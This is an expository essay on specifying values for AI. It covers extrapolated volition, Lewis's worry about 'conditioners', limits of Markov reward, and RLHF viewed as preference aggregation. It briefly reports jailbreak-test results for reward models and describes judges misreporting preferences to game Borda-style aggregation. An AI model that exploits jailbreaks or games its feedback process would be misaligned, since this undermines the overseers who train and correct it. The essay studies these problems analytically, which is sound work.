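A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could let the extrapolated people settle some of these questions themselves, including how the extrapolation should work. But the designer would still have to choose the first procedure for working out their answer, and a different procedure might lead to a different answer.

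The rule for combining preferences could decide what happens to Carl's neighbour. Suppose eleven people on the street still want him bankrupt after full extrapolation. If the machine needs everyone's agreement, he is safe, but a single objector could also block a hospital. If a large majority is enough, he is ruined. A designer who follows Russell has to decide whether to add up the strengths of all twelve people's preferences or exclude malicious ones, as Harsanyi did.

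### Lewis on values and nature

Carlsmith discusses an older objection to designs of this kind in an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis believed in an objective natural law, which he called the Tao, and he thought cultures everywhere had partly recognised it. He argued that people who reject it can't base values on something non-normative, such as instinct, because having an instinct doesn't show that we ought to obey it. Carlsmith remarks that the same argument would apply to Yudkowsky's "volition". What Ruth would want after long reflection is another fact about her, and Lewis would ask why anyone ought to act on it.

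On Arbital's account, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating our present way of deciding, much as "six" refers to the result of counting some apples. This needn't be obvious, so a person can understand the word "right" and still wonder whether what is right is the same as that result. Our present way of deciding also sets the standard, so a pill that made someone want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, just as a pill that made them miscount wouldn't change the number of apples.

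This explains how a person can be wrong about what is right, which is an advantage over simply equating the right with what people want. But unlike counting apples, which gives everyone the same number, extrapolation might give Ruth and Carl different verdicts about the bankruptcy. If it did, what "right" means for each of them wouldn't settle what a machine serving both ought to do. The proposed meaning is also a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, and Lewis rejected it.

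Lewis's larger worry was that one generation might learn to shape human nature so completely that it could choose the values of everyone born later. He called the few people who would make this choice "the conditioners". A teacher who believes in the Tao passes on values that bind both teacher and pupil, as grown birds teach young birds to fly. The conditioners would treat later people as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about. Carlsmith thinks advanced AI might put some people in a similar position. Even in a worldwide democratic process, the participants would be very few compared with the people affected, and coherent extrapolated volition would still base the decision on the present generation's preferences.

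Carlsmith accepts part of this worry but thinks that Lewis never properly faced the possibility that there is no objective morality. If there is none, Lewis has no better source of values to offer the conditioners. They could try to influence the future as little as possible, but people who build an AI can't leave its values to nature, because any way of building it will give it some. If they don't choose those values, the AI will end up with whatever values emerge from their efforts to make money, gain status or satisfy their curiosity.

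## Which values a reward signal can express, from the reward hypothesis to 2026

A designer who has found out what Ruth wants still has to convey it to a machine, which in reinforcement learning means writing a reward function. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* quotes his hypothesis, which covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". According to Sutton, we can treat having any goal as trying to make the expected total of a single number, which the agent receives over time, as large as possible. The hypothesis is about expressing values, so it could be true even if nobody knew how to identify or justify them. If it is true, a programmer could write any ethical theory as a reward function, and the format wouldn't favour one theory over another.

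### States, steps and discounts

Researchers usually describe the machine's task as a Markov decision process. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, define this process by its states, actions, probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ. The process has the Markov property if the present state and action are all we need to predict what happens next. For example, when a robot waters dry soil in Ruth's garden, the result doesn't depend on how the soil became dry. A reward function is likewise Markov if it depends only on the present step.

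If the discount factor γ is 0.9, three rewards of 10 in a row are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The discount is mostly a technical choice in a video game, but it becomes an ethical one if the rewards stand for people's welfare. With a γ of 0.99 per year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 37 per cent of the same benefit today. A utilitarian who thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally, whenever they live, would have to set γ to 1.

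### A goal that no reward fits

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. They consider three ways in which she might specify the task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides Bob's possible ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
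- An ordering of policies. She ranks some ways of behaving above others, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories. She ranks sequences of states and actions, for example by preferring that Bob reach the goal safely within thirty steps.

They prove that for each kind of task there are cases that no Markov reward captures.

Suppose Ruth's robot plants the front bed and then the back bed, each with either roses or lilies. She wants one bed of each and doesn't mind which is where. Let the robot earn *a* for roses in front, *b* for lilies in front, *c* for roses at the back and *d* for lilies at the back. The acceptable plans earn

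a + d and b + c,

and the unacceptable ones earn

a + c and b + d.

Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. But if each acceptable plan earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, so no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor. Abel and colleagues use a case of the same form, in which the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A fairness goal can have this form too. If a machine can help either Ruth or Carl on each of two days, and we want it to help each of them once in either order, no such reward will express our goal.

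If Ruth only wants at least one bed of roses, the robot can earn 1 for each bed of roses. The three acceptable plans then earn 2, 1 and 1, while two beds of lilies earn 0. But under this reward, two beds of roses are better than one. If Ruth considers all three acceptable plans equally good, lilies must earn as much as roses in each bed, which makes two beds of lilies just as good as the other plans. This is a problem for satisficers who think every option above some threshold is equally permissible.

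To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each set, an algorithm either found a suitable reward or reported that none existed. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People's goals aren't random sets, so these experiments don't show how often a real goal would lack a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know which environments the machine will work in before she can choose a reward for the task.

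We can solve the garden problem by adding to the state a record of what is in the front bed. The robot can then get a reward of 1 for choosing a different plant at the back. This is like redescribing the polite guest's options as "the medium slice while a bigger one is there". We can also let the state include the whole history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a suitable reward then exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the reward for each step can be whatever that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But the machine would need a complete memory, and it would rarely be in the same state twice, since twenty choices between two actions already produce more than a million possible histories.

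### What the hypothesis requires of a goal

Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories and gambles between histories, and they compare policies only by the histories the policies produce. This excludes some concerns. Suppose two robots have identical histories and never enter the neighbour's garden, but one of them would trample the flowers if it did. No reward can rank one robot above the other, but a virtue ethicist, who judges people by their character as well as what they do, might still think one is better.

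Given these assumptions, Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A stand for a step t followed by A. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. If γ(t) is 1, a person must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives them t followed by A on heads and B alone on tails, and the other gives them t followed by B on heads and A alone on tails. They must not care which of the two the extra step delays, even if they much prefer A to B.

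Under this axiom, an earlier event can reduce how much a later choice matters, even to nothing, but it can't reverse which option is better. Ruth's wish for variety breaks the axiom, because she wants lilies after roses and roses after lilies. Promises can break it too. If Ruth's friends need her van more than her sister does, she should lend it to them, unless she has already promised it to her sister. Duties of gratitude also depend on the past. A programmer can include these duties by recording promises and favours in the state, but she then has to know in advance which past events matter ethically.

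The other axioms commit her to particular kinds of trade-off. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that because of completeness, whoever writes a Markov reward has to reject the view that values such as happiness and justice can be incomparable. Independence and continuity exclude certain limits on harm, as Bowling and colleagues show with an artificial example. Suppose a town wants its delivery robots to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that they injure no more than one person a year on average:

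| Plan | Deliveries a year | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10,000 | 2 |
| Careful | 6,000 | 1 |
| No robots | 0 | 0 |

The town prefers the careful plan to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to use the robots at all. The fast plan then has an average of 5,000 deliveries and 1 injury, and the careful plan has 3,000 deliveries and half an injury. Both are within the limit, so the town now prefers the fast plan, and this reversal violates independence. The town's preferences also violate continuity. The town ranks the careful plan above having no robots, but any mixture of the careful and fast plans exceeds the limit, however small the chance of the fast one, so the town ranks every such mixture below having no robots.

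Arguably, the town is being unreasonable, since a coin toss shouldn't make a dangerous plan acceptable. The programmer could replace the limit with a penalty equal to 5,500 deliveries for each injury. The fast plan then scores −1,000, the careful plan 500 and no robots 0, which preserves the town's original order and avoids the reversal. But now more than 5,500 extra deliveries outweigh an injury. If a still faster plan caused one more injury and made 6,000 more deliveries, the robots would choose it over the fast plan. People who see a right not to be injured as a limit on what the town may do, rather than something to weigh against deliveries, will object to any such penalty, whatever its size.

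Programmers often set these reward values by trial and error. Rigley and colleagues report that papers on self-driving cars use collision penalties ranging from −10 to −1,000. They ask why a drone carrying medical supplies should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50, and propose taking the numbers from models that experts already use. For disaster relief, their reward multiplies three predictions: deaths, people affected and the cost of the damage. They report that this approach outperformed hand-set rewards. But because the predictions are multiplied, 10 per cent more damage raises a place's priority exactly as much as 10 per cent more deaths. Rigley and colleagues say that they assume equal importance, which is an ethical assumption about how to compare money with lives.

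In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse, or "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started. Whether this refutes Sutton's hypothesis depends partly on what we count as a goal. If we count something as a goal only when it satisfies the five axioms, the hypothesis is true, but only because we have excluded the counterexamples, as with the strict and loose definitions of consequentialism.

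### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that an agent could acquire perception, language and social skills by maximising almost any reward in a rich enough environment. A machine that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, persuade people to help and set up a company to collect pebbles. The paper, which Sutton co-wrote, distinguishes this proposal about intelligence from his earlier hypothesis about the goals that rewards can represent. Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't show that rewards express human values, since the pebble collector would be intelligent without caring about people.

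They do comment on goals in passing, saying that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans benefit Ruth and Carl by (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If we give Ruth's benefit a weight of w and Carl's a weight of 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. Whatever w is, one of the unequal plans scores at least 5, so the equal plan never scores highest, though an egalitarian might well choose it.

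The egalitarian could instead score each plan by the smaller of the two benefits, which is also a single number and gives 0, 0 and 4. But if the benefits arrive over many days, the value of today's help to Ruth depends on what she and Carl have already received, so the state has to include a running count, as it did with the garden beds. Vamplew and colleagues' objection is therefore a good one against weighted sums, but only a partial one against scalar rewards.

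They also mention lexicographic orderings, in which one consideration always comes first. If welfare comes in whole points from 0 to 99, a programmer can put promises first by subtracting 100 for each broken one. This works when the results are certain, but a 1 per cent risk of breaking a promise lowers the expected score by only 1 point. The machine will therefore take that risk to gain 2 points of welfare, which someone who puts promises strictly first would not do.

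### Which moral words apply to a reward

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which moral words a programmer can apply to an agent once she has chosen a reward that satisfies all the axioms. They distinguish four categories. *Good* and *bad* come in degrees, unlike *right* and *wrong*. A response is *fitting* if it is correct for the situation, as when someone donates to a medical charity because people are dying rather than to look good. A *reason* is a fact that counts for or against doing something.

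They begin with an agent whose reward represents its own interests:

| | Right or wrong | Good or bad | Fitting | A reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An action on its own is good for the agent if it earns a positive reward. It is right if it belongs to an optimal policy, even if it is bad on its own. Rewards come in amounts, so they can measure how good something is but can't be right or wrong.

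Two of these classifications are doubtful. Knoks and Slavkovik call an action fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy, but a policy specifies only what the agent does in each state. It therefore can't distinguish someone who donates because people are dying from someone who donates to look good, which is the distinction the category was meant to capture. They themselves raise problems for treating rewards as reasons, since there are usually several reasons for and against an act, of different kinds, and we can't always add them up.

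The same problem arises if we treat rewards as amounts of goodness, because a single number allows only one respect in which an act can be good. In their example, someone chooses between smoking a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, and going for a run, which is uncomfortable but healthy. If smoking gets 3 for pleasure and −5 for health, its reward is −2. We can't tell from −2 that smoking was good in any respect. This matters when someone asks the machine to justify its choice, since "it had the higher reward" doesn't tell them what made the chosen act better.

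The same mathematics can represent self-interest or morality, so Knoks and Slavkovik hold that moral words apply only if a distinct reward function represents morality. They illustrate this with "Cake or Death", a problem that David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman published in 2016. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can act immediately or ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing and asking is free, the expected rewards are

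bake immediately: ½ × 1 = 0.5

kill immediately: ½ × 3 = 1.5

ask, then act: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

So the agent asks, which its designers considered sensible. But if the companion answers "kill", the agent kills three people. The designers called the reward the "true ethical utility function", so killing is then morally right by the agent's own standard. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of having an explicit moral reward, but they consider this moral theory very odd. They also point out that the agent asks because asking maximises its expected reward, which has little to do with whether asking is moral. As with the saint and the sadist, the mathematics works equally well for either set of values.

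Their requirement is probably too strict as a rule about when we may use moral words. They apply it to a Pac-Man program that other researchers trained to avoid eating ghosts, using rewards learned from demonstrations. Because those rewards mix game points with moral penalties, Knoks and Slavkovik find no basis for calling the program's behaviour moral. But if a delivery robot knocks somebody over to save time, we can call that wrong by our own standards without knowing what its reward represents. Their requirement is more plausible if it concerns only what we can conclude from the reward itself.

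### Several rewards

With two rewards, the garden problem is easy even if the state doesn't record what is in the front bed. The robot earns a rose point for each bed of roses and a lily point for each bed of lilies, and a plan is acceptable if it earns at least one of each. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in the same state, some collection of rewards can characterise that set. Bowling and colleagues add that this extra expressiveness requires violating at least one of their axioms. Someone who rejects the axioms on ethical grounds may welcome this. But a format that fits every set of acceptable policies also fits the set containing only the policy that kills three people, so it doesn't help in choosing which set to specify.

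Using several rewards can still make a machine's trade-offs easier to see and change. A self-driving car has to balance travel time and energy against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't fix this balance permanently, since people disagree about ethics and their priorities change. If the machine learns good policies for many possible balances, its overseers can switch between them without retraining it. It can also explain the trade-offs it made and refer unfamiliar choices to a person. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. These are good reasons to keep the rewards separate, but the overseers still need an ethical view to decide how much weight to give the parrot's safety.

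Some designs settle such conflicts by ranking the rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which an agent maximises the reward for the most important value, then the next, and so on down a fixed list. This allows an act to be good in several respects, and it prevents the agent from trading the most important value for gains in the others, as a strict believer in rights would want. But the list includes the agent's own "achievement", which may rank above some of the moral values, so the agent sometimes puts its own task first.

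The fixed order also ignores how much is at stake in each case. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but keeping a promise on which someone's livelihood depends may matter more than sparing a child a small disappointment. If the list ranks children's welfare above promises, the agent will break the important promise to spare the child. The programmer could let the order depend on the situation, but she would then have to specify when each value comes first, and people with different ethical theories would specify it differently.

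## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017–2026

Programmers who can't write a suitable reward function by hand can train a neural network to learn one from people's judgements. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) claimed that this approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people give enough feedback. If they were right, a Kantian and a utilitarian could use the same method and each get a machine that acts on their own values.

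Leike and colleagues limited their claim to one agent and one user. They set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, as when someone who can't do a backflip recognises one. But companies now train language models on the judgements of many people, for use by many more, so they have to answer the questions Leike and colleagues set aside.

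### From choices to a reward

The usual version of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and players of video games without showing them a score. Three processes ran side by side:

- The agent acted, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
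- A person watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair.
- The program adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward function for backflips.

To fit the reward model, the program needs a formula that turns rewards into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers x is

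P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

This is the noisy rationality of inverse reinforcement learning, with β set to 1. If x's reward is 1 higher than y's, as with Ruth's tea and coffee, the model predicts that people will choose x 73 per cent of the time. Each choice of x adds −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to a total called the loss, and each choice of y adds −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The program searches for the rewards that minimize the loss. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave every prediction the same, so the choices can determine only the differences between rewards.

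With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train the language model to give answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula doesn't restrict what people may prefer. Ruth could train a reward model to favour well-kept gardens, and Carl could train one to favour his neighbour's losses. The method is therefore content-neutral in the modest sense. But before fitting a reward, someone has to choose and instruct the judges, select the answers they compare, and decide what to do when they disagree.

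### Judges, instructions and answers

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence task description and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, spending a few seconds on each pair. It hardly matters who judges a backflip, because people agree on what one looks like, but it matters more who judges a machine's advice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that uses customer feedback to train a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the customers come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

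Suppose that 80 per cent of the customers are rich and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the others gain 10. Mentioning it has an average value of

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2,

but it wins only 20 per cent of the comparisons. Asking the same customers a million more questions wouldn't change this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about pooling the choices of unrepresentative contractors, since a model trained on them doesn't represent society's preferences.

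Instructions can change the result even if the judges stay the same. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers of language models generally give their judges detailed guidance on which styles or values to favour. They also ask whether professional judges follow this guidance or their own values, and whether judging many pairs changes what the judges prefer.

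Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much the instructions can matter. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which judges chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained a reward model on each half and a third on both, and tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

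| Judges' instructions | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer earned more reward | Agreement with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the helpful answer | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Choose the harmless answer | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, in separate halves of the data | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent agreement, so the model trained only on harmlessness had learned almost nothing about helpfulness. Someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and the developers partly do so when they choose how many comparisons of each kind to collect.

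Researchers also decide which pairs the judges see and which responses to keep. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the choices, and asked people about the pairs on which these models disagreed most. Judges could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The program kept the ties but discarded the pairs that judges couldn't compare. So if a judge can't compare two answers because one is kinder and the other is more honest, the data leave out that opinion, and the reward model will rank the answers anyway. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, the method treats any two options as comparable.

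### Five judges and three answers

Suppose Carl asks a chatbot whether he should buy up his neighbour's debts. Answer A tells him bluntly not to, answer B sets out considerations on both sides, and answer C refuses to discuss it. Three judges rank the answers A, B, C. Two others dislike chatbots that tell people what to do, and rank them B, C, A. If every judge compares every pair, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

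| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (balanced) | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C (refusal) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Three of the five judges prefer A to B, but the reward model puts B first. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These rewards imply that judges choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, but they do so only 40 per cent of the time. No three rewards can match the judges' choices on all three pairs, and winning every comparison with C raises B's reward.

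Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which judge is choosing. They show that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to ranking answers by the average share of comparisons they win. The theorem assumes unlimited data, spread evenly over the pairs of answers, and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer.

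In the proof, the loss is as small as possible, so changing B's reward slightly can't reduce it. This is true only if the model's predicted average win rate for B equals B's actual average. In the example, the model predicts that B wins 58 per cent of its comparisons with A and 82 per cent with C. These average 70 per cent, as do the actual rates of 40 and 100 per cent. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average, the answer with the best actual average must have the highest reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the main step to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

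A small change in procedure can put A first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, and discard the margin. A then beats both B and C, so it gets the highest reward. This procedure follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the developer leaves out C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. B therefore comes first only when C is included, even though every judge prefers B to C. Borda count thus violates the condition on ranking pairs that Arrow attributed to Bergson. Adding near-copies can also change the winner. If the chatbot produces three paraphrases of A, which judges like exactly as much as the original, A wins 0.54 of its comparisons on average and B wins 0.52, so A comes first. The number of paraphrases depends on how the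 chatbot happens to write, not on anyone's values.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. But the developer then has to decide when two answers count as close. Two refusals might differ only in tone, and people may disagree about whether tone matters.

Judges who understand the rule can exploit it. The three who like blunt answers could pretend to prefer the refusal to the balanced answer. The averages would then be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A, their favourite, would win. Their reported choices would also be worse evidence of what they value.

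### Disagreement as error or as a difference in values

We could object that a reward model is meant to estimate something, not to combine votes fairly. When five people estimate the weight of an ox, we treat their differences as errors and look for the best estimate. Fitting a reward model makes sense on similar grounds if the judges are all trying to perceive the same thing, such as which of two answers has the right arithmetic.

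Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this can work when hidden context affects all answers in the same random way. The fitted rewards then rank answers by their average utility. But the two judges who dislike blunt advice aren't making random errors. They consistently apply a standard about how chatbots should treat people. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that we should treat the reward as an estimate of a common truth only where there is one, and as a collective decision where people's values legitimately differ.

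A developer might avoid the question by giving each judge their own β, so that the model gives more weight to reliable judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the same judge may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. A single β per judge also can't distinguish someone who often makes mistakes from someone who consistently values different things. If the two judges usually disagree with the other three, the model may treat them as careless.

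The problem remains with a single user, because a person's choices also depend on hidden context such as mood or the day of the week. If Ruth prefers salad recipes on Mondays and cake recipes on Fridays, a reward model that isn't given the day will combine the two preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone can't show whether choices like her Friday ones are mistakes.

If the disagreement is about values, there are several reasonable ways to resolve it. A believer in majority rule will choose A. Someone who wants an answer that everybody can accept will choose B, because nobody ranks it last. A utilitarian will want to know how much each judge cares, which the rankings don't show. Suppose we had utilities on a common scale, and they were one of these:

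| | Three judges (A, B, C) | Two judges (A, B, C) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 30 | 47 |
| Second possibility | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 46 | 23 |

Both possibilities produce the same choices, but B has the larger total in the first and A does in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that is given only such choices can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited data. Calculating Harsanyi's sum therefore requires information that these comparisons don't contain. Whoever picks Borda count, majority rule or another rule has to decide whether broad acceptance matters more than majority support, which is a question about fairness.

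### Axioms and average utility

Researchers have tried to choose between such rules by asking which general conditions a good rule should meet. Ge and colleagues tested rules against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to adopt any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. In the example, that ranking is A, B, C, so a reward model that puts B first violates the second condition.

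Pareto optimality is hard to reject in this setting, and Borda count satisfies it. But real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they have to score answers that no judge has seen. Ge and colleagues studied models that add up points for an answer's features. If the program raises the points for politeness to fit one set of choices, the scores of all polite answers change. To reduce the total loss, it may therefore rank two answers against the judges' unanimous choice. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. Taking majority votes first restores majority consistency, but they prove that any such rule that uses only majorities must sometimes violate Pareto optimality.

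They also designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It considers only rankings that respect unanimous choices, and favours answers that beat many others by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry method, on both artificial and real data. These are clear improvements for anyone who accepts the conditions, but someone who prefers B because everybody can live with it has no reason to accept majority consistency.

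Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead ask how much average utility people lose. They point out that RLHF fits one utility function to everybody's choices, as if a single "mythical" user had made them all. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose noisily but are more consistent when their preferences are stronger.

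Noise therefore gives some information about how much people care, but often too little. Suppose three people value X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while a fourth values X at 0 and Y at 1. If β is 10, each of the first three chooses X about 73 per cent of the time, and the fourth almost always chooses Y. The fourth person cares ten times as much as any of the others, but can't choose Y more than 100 per cent of the time. X wins 55 per cent of the comparisons overall, so a method that goes by these choices picks X, even though X produces a total utility of 0.3 and Y would have produced 1.

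Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can avoid a distortion of about β/2 in some populations. With a β of 10, people might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had. When β is large, Borda count's distortion can be about twice the β/2 limit or more. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β once developers add the penalty for moving away from the original model.

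Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit without fitting a reward. It looks for a way of answering that wins at least half of people's comparisons with any alternative. With the five judges, it always gives answer A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer beats both of the others, so the method picks among the three at random.

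Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as a minimal requirement, but egalitarians might not accept it as the standard. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but an egalitarian who multiplies utilities prefers the first answer, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A bound on lost average utility measures how well a method serves utilitarians, so an egalitarian would need a different bound.

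### Several rewards at once

When developers train against a single reward, disagreement among judges can largely disappear from the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A, B or C, training with the rewards above and a moderate penalty makes it give B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With a penalty a fifth as large, it gives B 82 per cent of the time and A 18 per cent, and hardly ever refuses. The smaller penalty turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, even though most judges preferred A to B.

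Some researchers therefore try to record the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of possible rewards, which is wide when hidden context affects people's choices about it. In one version of their jailbreak test, when they scored each answer by nearly the worst reward in its range, the share of jailbreaks for which the model favoured the harmful answer fell from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent. The model's agreement with judges on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the method reduces that kind of failure. But this scoring also gives a small group of objectors great influence over what the chatbot will say, which is less attractive if their objections are prejudiced.

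Other methods learn a separate reward for each group. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask people which of two sequences of actions they prefer overall and which better serves each value on a given list. Their algorithm learns what the values mean, sorts people into clusters with similar priorities, and trains a policy for each cluster. They designed it to represent everyone accurately with as few clusters as possible. The five judges would need two clusters, because a single cluster would misrepresent at least one of them.

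They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. This seems reasonable in medicine, their example, but less so for values such as "fairness", because people often disagree about what the word means. They also represent each group's priorities as a weighted sum, which can't select some balanced compromises.

We can also give each person their own reward model. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns from the conflicting choices of a crowd how to adapt a system to a new user. Personalisation works well when the answer affects only that user. If Ruth likes blunt advice about roses and Carl doesn't, neither loses anything when the other gets what they want. But if Carl's reward model favours plans for ruining his neighbour, the answer affects the neighbour too, who had no part in training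 the model. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing opinions.

If an answer affects other people, we still have to combine the separate models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes treating each person's reward model as a juror and choosing an answer by a voting rule. It builds each reward model from a small set of shared components, so a few comparisons are enough to add someone to the jury. The voting rule is easier to see and change than one hidden in a loss function. Someone still has to choose the jury and the rule, and decide whether to follow Harsanyi in excluding malicious preferences.

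### Whether adjustable choices make the method neutral

Lambert and colleagues list four assumptions that the method takes from older fields. These are that human preferences exist, that we can measure all of them, that a higher measured reward means better behaviour, and that problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions. They add six "presumptions", which they describe as common practices in the field:

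- Programs can find optimal solutions with limited data, even in complex environments.
- Rewards remain a useful target even though people's preferences change with time and context.
- Choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values.
- One model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their utilities.
- The only preferences in the model come from the data that developers collected for it.
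- Training draws on users' preferences uniformly.

Several of these are factual or technical, and could be false even if everyone agreed about ethics. Researchers can test the fifth, for example, by auditing trained reward models. The fourth and sixth involve ethics more directly. Aggregating people's utilities requires a rate of exchange between one person's utility and another's. And training that treats a comparison about medical advice like one about recipes gives them equal importance, which few people would endorse.

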